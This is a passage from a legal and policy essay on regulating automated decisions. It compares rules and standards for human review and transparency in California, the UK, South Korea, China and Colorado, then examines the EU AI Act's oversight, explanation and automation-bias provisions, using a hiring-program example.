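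A better reply is that a flawed model can affect every applicant in the country in the same way. A prejudiced caseworker affects only the people she deals with, and a colleague may decide the next application differently. An authority can also choose an interpretable model, an option it does not have when hiring staff. The partial opacity of human judgement therefore does not justify using an opaque model when a clearer one would work as well.

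The comparison with people does count against a complete ban on opaque models. If a passenger information unit gives up its model and lets officers choose by instinct whom to search, passengers may be no better informed and the searches no fairer. The officers would also need criteria written down in advance, and someone would have to check whom they stopped.

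## The choices in writing a general rule

Courts in Paris, Luxembourg and Houston derived limits on opaque systems from broad rights, one dispute at a time. But a firm buying a hiring program needs to know what the law requires before a dispute arises. To set out those requirements in advance, a legislature has to decide how precise to be, whether to write one law or many, whether to name a technology, whom to bind and when to act.

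### What precision costs

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by who works out what the law requires, and when. With a rule, the legislature does this once, before anyone acts. With a standard, the legislature does little of the work, so everyone who has to comply needs advice on how a court would rule, and the courts then have to work it out as well. A precise rule is therefore worth the effort of writing when many similar cases will arise.

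Suppose a rule about human review costs 500 to write and 1 to apply to each case, while a standard costs 50 to write and 4 to apply to each case. For *n* cases, the rule costs 500 + *n* and the standard costs 50 + 4*n*. They cost the same at 150 cases, and the rule is cheaper beyond that.

| Cases | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 520 | 130 |
| 150 | 650 | 650 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 4,050 |

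A case here is any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, whether by asking a lawyer or by going to court. One recruitment program may rank thousands of applicants a week, but that volume favors rules only if the cases are alike. If the 1,000 cases were spread over ten kinds of decision, from hiring to reading scans, and each kind needed its own rule, the rules would cost 6,000 in total, while the single standard would still cost only 4,050.

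Published rulings also make a standard cheaper to apply over time. If they cut the cost per case from 4 to 2 after the first 50 cases, the rule is cheaper only when there are more than 350 cases. These savings depend on people going to court, and few rejected job applicants do.

A rule will also fit some cases badly, as the 50 km/h limit does on an empty road. If it gives the wrong result in one case in ten, and each mistake costs 20, the rule's cost per case rises from 1 to 3 and the break-even point moves to 450. Standards cause mistakes too, because people guess wrongly what a court will say or don't pay for advice. All these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the calculation shows why a drafter should ask how many similar cases the text will govern before somebody has to rewrite it.

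### Human involvement in California and Britain

California and the United Kingdom both attach duties to decisions that a program makes without a person, and both had to say how much a person must do before the duties fall away. California wrote a test. Its regulations, as Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes them, recognise human involvement only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the program's output and use it to make the decision;
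- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business that fails the test must tell people about the program before using it and give them access to information about how it processed their data. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the regulations apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data. The duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

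The UK chose a legal standard. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of GDPR Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The act does not define "meaningful", but it requires considering, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If Parliament approves, ministers may later specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

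The act also made it easier for firms to automate decisions. They may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person affected and let that person comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Inside Privacy reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a shift from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

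A recruiter who sees each applicant's score but not the application, and who may overrule the program, fails the second condition in California because she does not look at the other relevant information. In Britain she probably fails too, but her employer's lawyer has to predict what the regulator or a court would think. If she gets the application and ninety seconds to read it, the answer is uncertain in both places. California's test does not mention time, and whether someone has "analysed" a file in ninety seconds is a matter of judgement, so parts of the Californian rule are standards too.

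Some evidence suggests that employers struggle with vague wording. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions. According to Chambers and Partners, the key finding was that these employers did not realise this. The conversations took place before the new wording applied, so they are evidence of a problem with the old word "solely" more than with the new act. A three-part test would also not have helped employers who did not look it up.

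The British standard took Parliament little work to write, but others are now spending time and money to make it clearer. ICO (2026), a draft assessment of the regulator's new guidance, reports inconsistent practice on meaningful human involvement and calculates what each organisation will spend on learning the guidance. The regulator must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon (2026) expected later in the year. If the code is detailed, British firms will have something close to a rule, and the regulator will be able to revise it more easily than Parliament could.

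A few words in a rule can change how much human involvement it requires. Under the act, a decision by the intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The decision avoids that label if an officer could have intervened but never did, though this would not be enough for an ordinary employer.

Both laws have a weakness that more exact wording would not fix. A business that properly involves a person is exempt from the duties that come with automation, including the duty to tell people about the program. The National Law Review calls this the "human involvement" exception and expects fairly senior staff to do the reviewing. The exception helps by giving firms a reason to pay for real review. But each firm judges whether its own review qualifies, and applicants who don't know about the program are unlikely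 to ask whether the review took place.

### One law for every sector

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers almost the whole economy. Firms that supply "high-impact" AI must manage risks, arrange for people to supervise the system, keep documents, and prepare to explain the main criteria behind its results as far as technically possible. High-impact fields include drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, transport, hiring, lending, public services and school assessment. Firms must also tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

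The duty of human supervision requires different things in these fields. To supervise a system, an operator at a waterworks needs an alarm, a manual valve and perhaps two minutes, while a recruiter needs the applications and several days. A statute that covers both can require little more than that somebody supervise, so the useful detail has to come from ministerial decrees and guidelines.

The main argument for separate laws is that each can be fitted to its sector. A medical regulator already knows how to read a clinical trial, can require evidence about a particular kind of scan, and can change that requirement without reopening the rules for banks. Sector laws also fit Kaplow's analysis, because cases within one sector resemble each other, so a precise rule is more likely to be worth the effort of writing it.

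But sector laws leave gaps. When firms started selling programs that screen tenants, many places had no regulator of landlords comparable to a medical regulator. A supplier that sells one ranking model to employers, landlords and colleges would have to follow three definitions of human review. Chesterman rightly finds a single approach for every use of AI inappropriate and a specific law for every use impractical, but the drafter must still decide how general a rule between those extremes should be.

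As a compromise, the Korean act treats a firm as compliant if it has taken equivalent measures under another law, as set out by decree. The general act is then mainly a fallback for fields without detailed rules of their own.

Colorado's AI law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has similar clauses, and one of them leaves a gap. The bill treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's existing law on algorithms and unfair discrimination. This makes sense, because that law deals with the same problem. The bill also exempts most health-care decisions by organisations that come under the federal health privacy law. That law protects patients' records but does not require anyone to reconsider a treatment decision that a program influenced, so the exemption removes many patients' right to human review without replacing it. A drafter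 who defers to a sector law should check that it contains the same protection as well as covering the same organisations.

### Naming the technology

The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI is an extreme case of neutral drafting. States must ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks" of AI systems. The treaty names no technique, and each state may either apply its duties directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

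A vaguely worded text will not go out of date, but it is also hard to break. One state could require a full explanation of every automated refusal and another only a line of small print, and both could call their requirements adequate. The wording is vague partly because countries with very different legal systems have to agree on it. It does not determine a firm's obligations until a national legislature has acted.

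China's labelling measures show how specific a transparency law can be. Four government agencies issued them in March 2025, and they have applied since 1 September that year. Services that generate text, images, sound or video must add a label that people can see or hear, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Online platforms check for the hidden label when a user uploads a file. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the user declares the content AI-generated, they tell viewers that it may be AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but they detect traces of generation, they mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

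A compulsory technical standard adds the measurements. The text on an image must be at least 5 per cent as high as the image's shortest side. A sound file may carry a spoken notice or a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code. An inspector can check both in seconds, but she would need a legal opinion to decide whether something meets the treaty's standard of "adequate transparency".

People can still get around the labeling measures without violating any specific requirement, or can remove the label. A screenshot of a generated picture loses the metadata, and someone who runs an open model on his own computer uses no service that would add a label. The measures also do not help a person who is refused a loan by a program, because they apply to generated content rather than decisions. China's data protection law of 2021 covers such decisions separately.

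Specific rules therefore need frequent rewriting, which changes the earlier calculation. If the legislature has to pay 500 for a new rule every time the technology changes, while the standard's text survives, each rule has to serve at least 167 cases before it is rewritten. China reduces this cost by keeping measurements in the technical standard, which officials can replace without changing the measures themselves. South Korea's duties for the most powerful models depend partly on the amount of computation used in training, and the figure, 10^26 operations, is similarly in a decree rather than in the act.

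Laws that avoid naming particular AI techniques may still name AI. The Korean act and the treaty both apply to systems that infer their outputs, which mostly excludes ordinary software that follows a fixed formula. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which divided a yearly income by 26, would probably have fallen outside both, but a law about decisions would have covered it. Under the ICO's guidance, a system need not involve AI or complex algorithms to come within the British provisions. California's privacy agency reports in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it deleted its definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "deepfake" because it no longer needed them.

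A law can also be so broad that it covers a pocket calculator. Chesterman raises this objection to proposals to ban government algorithms altogether, since almost any definition of an algorithm might include arithmetic. Colorado addresses the problem by excluding a list of technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. Such lists become outdated too, because a spell-checker may now contain a language model that could also grade an applicant's letter.

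Business groups want a larger exclusion. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks Colorado to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because the tools exercise no discretion of their own. They don't, but that is a poor reason to exempt them. Robodebt's software exercised no discretion either, and people still needed notice, a correct record and someone who would listen.

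### Who owes the duty

Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new act starts on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date in late November.

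Both versions cover "consequential" decisions in fields such as jobs, housing, lending and education. Colorado calls the firm that makes the system the "developer", while EU law uses the term "provider".

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it | A program's output materially influences the decision |
| Developer | Takes reasonable care to prevent discrimination; documents the system | Documents the system; reports important updates to deployers |
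| Deployer | Takes reasonable care; runs a risk programme; assesses impacts; gives notice and the main reasons for a refusal | Gives notice; after a refusal, describes the decision and the program's role in it within 30 days |
| Affected person | Can correct data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Can correct data and obtain human review, as far as commercially reasonable |

Each kind of duty makes up for a weakness in the others. The developer knows the program and the employer knows how it uses the program, but neither would notice a wrong date in an applicant's record. The applicant can spot the error, but she can act only after the refusal and only if she knows her rights.

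The 2026 act shifts the emphasis from the first two groups to the third. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the act removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Davis Polk adds that it also drops the requirements for risk programmes and impact assessments. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the act confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under it. The act divides liability between them according to fault and voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination.

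What is left closely resembles Chesterman's programme, in which old law deals with discrimination and new law secures transparency and human control. This does not prove him right, since the legislature acted under pressure from industry and a federal lawsuit, but it does show a drawback of his division. The 2024 act required firms to look for bias before anyone complained. Under the 2026 act, a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination and bring a claim. She also gets less help than before, because the deployer must say what part the program played in its decision but no longer has to state the main reasons for it.

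The new text is, however, more exact about human review than California's or Britain's. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, have training, consider the available primary evidence, know the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". The definition omits only a requirement that the reviewer have enough time. But the right to review applies "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a firm that makes 100,000 decisions a year may argue that it cannot afford reviews that meet the definition.

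The trigger is just as important, because none of these duties arise without it. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Unlike California's test, this can cover a decision that a person reviewed carefully, so a firm cannot avoid the duty of notice just by adding a reviewer. But influence is hard to prove, because even the recruiter may not know whether the score changed her mind.

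Colorado's attorney general, who has to write the detailed rules, therefore proposed in an October 2026 draft that an output be presumed a material influence if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker looked at it, and it matched the decision. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A skilled reviewer will usually reach the same conclusion as an accurate program, even if she reaches it independently.

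He is right about the logic, but the draft lets a firm rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. The firm holds that evidence and the applicant doesn't, so it is reasonable to make the firm produce it. The presumption would also do little harm where it is wrong, because the firm would have to send a notice and offer a review that a careful employer could easily provide.

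Enforcement is the act's weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce its duties, and until 2030 he must normally give a firm 60 days to correct a violation he thinks can be cured, unless the firm acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules in October, but these will not help applicants much if the attorney general's staff don't have time to read their complaints.

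### When to legislate

In 1980, David Collingridge described a problem of timing now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, a government can control it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and controlling it is slow and expensive.

Chesterman uses the car as an example. In 1906 a British royal commission studied the risks of motor traffic and thought the chief one was dust. Transport now produces about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions, and every attempt to reduce them meets economic and political resistance. The commissioners were not careless, since nobody could have written a sensible emissions rule in 1906.

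The precautionary principle, which Chesterman applies to advanced AI, addresses the first half of the dilemma. In the weak form that states adopted for the environment at Rio in 1992, uncertainty is no excuse for delay. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, because no government waits for certainty before it acts. A strong form forbids an activity until its supporters prove it safe. Critics call that self-defeating, since the precaution itself would also have to be proved safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that public fear is a bad guide to which risks deserve precautions, because people give losses too much weight and react to recent events.

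The principle offers little guidance on hiring programs or benefit software, whose harms are familiar. A legislature can estimate how many people a bad program would wrongly refuse and compare that number with the cost of review.

A government can also wait, which Chesterman calls "masterly inactivity", a nineteenth-century phrase for British policy in Afghanistan. He notes that Britain's involvement there ended in humiliating defeat. He distinguishes a government that lets things happen from one that watches the market, talks to firms and encourages standards while it decides what to do. In his view, waiting is not a strategy, but it can give a government time to develop one.

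Collingridge preferred to keep decisions reversible, which is probably the best advice for the two principles. Suppose an employer buys a ranking program and dismisses most of its recruiters. If, five years later, the legislature requires human review, the employer has nobody who can do it and no records of how the program made its past decisions. A duty to keep records and a few trained reviewers would have cost little at the start and left the legislature free to require review later. Exact rules about how long a review must take can wait until somebody has studied how reviewers work.

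Parts of the Colorado act follow this approach. Developers and deployers must keep records for at least three years, and from January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases he brought and how many firms corrected their violations. The legislature will therefore have some information about how the act works before the correction period expires. Britain's power to define "meaningful" by regulation serves the same purpose if ministers use it.

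Crenshaw also asks for a delay of at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, partly because the rules will appear only shortly before January. The attorney general has offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw says this gives firms nothing definite to plan with. The complaint is fair, since the offer isn't binding, but the state has already postponed its AI law once and then rewritten it, and employers and landlords have kept using the programs in the meantime.

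### Three kinds of problem

Much of the difficulty comes from treating AI as a single thing to regulate. Chesterman sorts the problems into three classes, each of which calls for a different kind of law:

- **Managed risks.** Most private uses cause harms that a legislature can weigh against benefits and leave to liability and insurance. Where the risks are hard to estimate, a regulator can let firms try a product on a small scale under supervision, in a so-called sandbox, as Britain has done for financial technology since 2016.
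- **Red lines.** Some uses, such as letting a machine decide to kill, are wrong whatever their benefits, and the law should forbid them.
- **Legitimate process.** Some public decisions are acceptable only if an accountable person takes them in a way that others can examine and challenge.

The sorting makes the drafting choices easier. Managed risks suit sector laws that regulators can revise often, because the right precautions differ between a scanner and a lorry and will change over time. A red line should be precise, because nobody should have to guess where an absolute prohibition begins. It should also describe what the machine does rather than how it works, since a ban on weapons that use neural networks would be out of date once a new technique replaced them. Rules about legitimate process should cover all public bodies and all software, or a government could avoid them by choosing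 a simpler program.

A legislature that uses a system of classification must still decide which class a problem belongs to. In 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. Other cities treat the same technology as a risk to manage, or allow it if officers follow a procedure. The disagreement is about how much surveillance people should have to accept, and classification cannot resolve it.

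Private decisions about jobs, homes and credit fit the scheme badly. An employer is not a public office-holder, so hiring would count as a managed risk. But an applicant rejected by a program usually complains that nobody looked at her application or told her why it failed, which is a complaint about process rather than the program's error rate. California and Colorado both give her procedural rights against private firms, and the GDPR has done so since 2018.

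A legislature that extends such rights to decisions by firms has to make sure that its concessions to business do not also apply to public bodies. Colorado's act covers public benefits as well as jobs and housing, and offers human review in all of them only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. That limit may be fair for a small landlord, but the cost of a caseworker's time is a poor reason to deny human review to a family that has lost its benefits.

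## The EU AI Act: from principle to technical standard

The EU's AI Act combines several of these drafting choices. It covers nearly every sector, states its main duties as legal standards such as "effective" oversight, and leaves the measurements to technical standards that specialists can revise without amending the law. To find out what either principle requires of a hiring program, an engineer has to read the European ethics guidelines of 2019, then the articles of the Act, and then a technical standard that is still a draft.

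### From the guidelines to the Act

The guidelines were soft law. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that such texts had limited practical effect because they left companies and public bodies broad discretion. The Act replaces much of that discretion with duties and fines.

The Act also applies the duties to far fewer systems. The guidelines concerned AI in general, but the Act's rules on oversight cover only "high-risk" systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that these make up 5 to 15 per cent of the AI systems on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and asylum.

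A provider may decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks an assessment that a person has completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system can still sway people through automation bias, and that no authority reviews the provider's decision before the system goes on sale. The gap is smaller for hiring because the exception never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exception must also document its reasons and register the system.

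The Act does not use the guidelines' terms for a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), reintroduced the three ideas in a non-binding guide, which adds that the less a person can oversee a system, the stricter the other checks must be. The Act requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider cannot tell from this phrase whether a person must approve every decision or only be able to stop the system.

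### The overseer's five abilities

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, begins by requiring providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

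The provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. A hiring program might hide its score until the recruiter has noted her own opinion, for instance, or come with an instruction that nobody should review more than 100 applications a day. Either way, the system must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results;
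2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

An inspector could not check the principle alone, but she can check parts of this list, such as whether there is a stop button and whether a recruiter can reopen a rejected application. Of the five things a person needs for meaningful control, the list covers information, competence and authority but omits time and answerability. A recruiter could therefore have all five abilities on the list but only six seconds for each application. The word "effectively" might fill the gap if a court decides that nobody can oversee a program at that pace.

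Article 14 is most exact about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. If a stadium that may lawfully use such cameras gets a match with a banned fan, it must not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten, two independent reviewers would both accept only one in a hundred, but the rate would stay at one in ten if the second reviewer just copied the first. Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between, because a close lookalike may fool both of them.

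EU or national legislators can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In those fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception removes the protection where people may need it most. When the police search recorded images, a separate provision forbids them to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but one officer's review may be enough to satisfy it.

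### What the deployer has to add

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement is probably the best legal basis for demanding enough time for review, since a reviewer with far too many files does not have the necessary support. But the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it sets no ratio of reviewers to decisions.

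Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which gives the provider some power over how the deployer's staff work. For example, if the instructions for screening software limit each reviewer to 100 job applications a day, an employer who ignores the limit breaks the Act. But providers have little commercial reason to set such a limit, because employers buy the software to save time.

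An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them, and must tell job applicants that the system helps to decide about them. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and alert the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if an applicant first suspects a problem after that. Colorado's new act requires records to be kept for three years.

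In July 2026 the EU weakened a related duty on training. The Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now requires them only to support their staff's learning, without guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. This regulation is already law, unlike the proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent, but this requirement does not cover the managers who set their workload.

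### Transparency for deployers, the public and applicants

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also give the deployer clear instructions. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people.

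The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". This suggests that a high-risk system need not have such features. If so, the article is much more permissive than the French rule that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm it cannot explain.

A provider may not have the information it is supposed to pass on. Many hiring programs now contain a large language model from another company. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff, point out that the hiring program's provider is responsible for compliance but may not be able to get the necessary technical details from the model's supplier. The employer then has less information for overseeing the program and less to tell applicants.

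Article 50 covers transparency towards the public and applies to many systems that are not high-risk. According to the European Commission, providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control. California and Britain have similar exceptions, which remove the duty to disclose the use of a machine when a person is involved. A newspaper can therefore omit the label if an editor reads the article, which is reasonable if she checks the facts but much less so if she only corrects the punctuation.

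The Commission has issued guidelines on these duties and, in June 2026, a voluntary code of practice. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the labelling duty for text does not cover an AI-generated fantasy novel, or a news summary visible only to the user who requested it.

Article 86 lets people, such as rejected job applicants, ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

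Because of that last condition, the research programme AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. This is probably true of fully automated refusals, for which the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling already requires a fairly detailed explanation. But Article 86 also covers decisions that a recruiter really makes herself with the help of a score, which the GDPR right mostly does not cover. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 requires only a "clear and meaningful" explanation, and the employer does not have to say what would have changed the result.

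### When the duties start

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left most of the others alone.

| Provision | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50, disclosure to the public | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market |
| Article 86, explanation to affected people | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
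| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for the uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The date when Article 86 starts to apply is not entirely certain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk start to apply only in December 2027. An employer could argue that no system legally has that status until then, and an applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list that has been in the Act since 2024. If somebody sues before the end of 2027, a court will have to decide.

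Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after that date. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline also exempts later units of the same model. An employer could buy a hiring program in 2029 and have no obligations under Article 26, provided the design has stayed the same since 2027. This will be less common for software than for machines because providers update software often, but the exemption gives them a reason to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

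The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those on oversight and transparency, for products covered by safety laws that give equal or better protection. Unlike Colorado's exemption for health care, this one requires a comparison of the protections. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where the limits apply.

The EU said it delayed mainly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Member states were supposed to set up market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, by 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) found in July that most states were not on track.

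### A draft standard for oversight

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write technical standards for the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight and transparency among the subjects. A standard written at the Commission's request can become a "harmonised standard" when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

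A provider who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show that it doesn't. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they must provide their own evidence of compliance. A code of practice, like the one on generated content, gives no such presumption.

This matters more because most providers of systems for the uses listed in Annex III assess their own compliance. Of those uses, only biometrics currently requires an outside assessor, and only in some cases. For a hiring program, an official may not examine the provider's claims until somebody complains, and the provider can then respond by showing that it followed the standard.

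The proposed standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Germany's standards body, DIN, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Oversight had earlier shared a draft with other topics. In December 2025, AESIA's guide still referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and oversight. By March 2026, part 3 covered transparency and oversight, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from Serbia's ISS. The August version covers oversight alone. Logging has its own draft, which went out for comment in May.

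The outline from DIN divides oversight measures into three categories. An insulin pump that chooses its own doses could use all of them:

- **Retrospective review:** a doctor goes through the past week's doses and adjusts the settings.
- **Alert-triggered intervention:** the pump sounds an alarm before an unusually large dose, and the patient can cancel it.
- **Continuous monitoring:** a nurse watches the readings while the patient is in hospital.

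The draft makes these choices part of risk management, with clauses on identifying what could go wrong and how quickly somebody would have to react. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. AESIA explains why oversight matters with the example of a pump that proposes a wrong dose after a sensor fails. No doctor checks the dose, and the patient injects it. But no doctor can check every dose a pump proposes day and night, so its maker has to rely on dose limits, alarms and later review.

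A clause on infeasibility is necessary because some systems, such as those that regulate blood sugar, must sometimes act before a doctor can respond. But providers may be tempted to call human intervention infeasible when it is only expensive. Providers of hiring software should not be able to use the clause at all, because a job application can wait a week for human review.

Other clauses in the draft go further than the Act. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, while the draft includes testing for it. The draft also covers overload, and treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions. In a hiring program, these might mean ignoring a score, changing it, and reopening an application after the rejection has been sent. For biometric systems, the draft covers ways to block identifications that nobody has reviewed and to keep reviewers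 independent of each other.

### Ten thousand applications

An employer receives 10,000 applications for a trainee scheme and gives two reviewers eight hours each to check a program's ranking. Together they have 5.76 seconds per application. If they check only the 5 per cent that the program flags for review, they have about 115 seconds for each of those 500 applications.

Checking all 10,000 this way is not effective oversight on any sensible reading of Article 14. In under six seconds, a reviewer can notice that a score looks odd, but she cannot read the application and form her own view.

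With 115 seconds she can read a short CV and compare it with the job description. But nobody looks at the other 9,500 applications, so the result depends on which ones the program flags. Punzi and colleagues describe how such programs extract information from each CV and then score it, and note that unusual layouts make extraction difficult. If the program misses a column listing five years of experience, it may give the applicant a low score with high confidence, and if it flags only borderline cases, nobody will then review the application.

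The employer could do better by having the reviewers read 400 flagged files and 100 rejected ones chosen at random. If 2 per cent of the rejections are wrong, the random files will contain about two mistakes on average, though there is a 13 per cent chance that they contain none. Even if the reviewers find both, most wrongly rejected applicants get no direct help. But the employer learns that the program probably made well over a hundred such mistakes, and can correct the fault and run the program again. Giving every application 115 seconds would find more mistakes, but it would take 40 working days instead of two. The Act requires proportionate oversight but does not specify how many wrongly rejected applicants would justify the extra 38 days.

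Having reviewers handle only flagged files is the better arrangement under the AI Act, but it more clearly triggers the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. The program alone rejects thousands of people, and under Article 22 the employer needs their explicit consent or another legal ground for that. Six-second reviews at least involve a person in every decision, although a court would probably call her role symbolic. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly conclude that an organisation can meet the Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22.

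Who has to show that either arrangement is effective depends on which part is questioned. The provider must be able to demonstrate that its design allows effective oversight, and a harmonised standard would make that easier. The employer is responsible for the reviewers' training, authority and support. But an authority that wants to fine the employer has to establish the violation, and the employer does not have to prove anything to the applicants. They can ask for an explanation under Article 86 and complain to the authority, but neither step obliges the employer to tell them that the reviewers had six seconds.

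### Who can prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier know of no EU provision before Article 14 that names a cognitive bias. They criticise the article for placing the duty on the provider, when many of the causes of over-reliance on a machine lie in the deployer's workplace. According to the psychological research they cite, over-reliance depends partly on how the screen presents the machine's output, which the provider controls. It also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether the overseer has to answer for the outcome, which are mostly up to the deployer.

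They also fear that providers will treat the duty as a duty to notify. A provider could, for example, show a warning about automation bias above every application. A reviewer with 5.76 seconds per file would then spend much of that time reading the warning or, more likely, learn to ignore it.

One answer is to read the two articles together. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible that the "competence, training" and "support" in Article 26 include making overseers aware of automation bias, so that the employer shares the duty as far as it controls the causes of that bias. No court has confirmed this reading, but it makes sense because an employer can hardly claim to support its reviewers while giving them an impossible workload.

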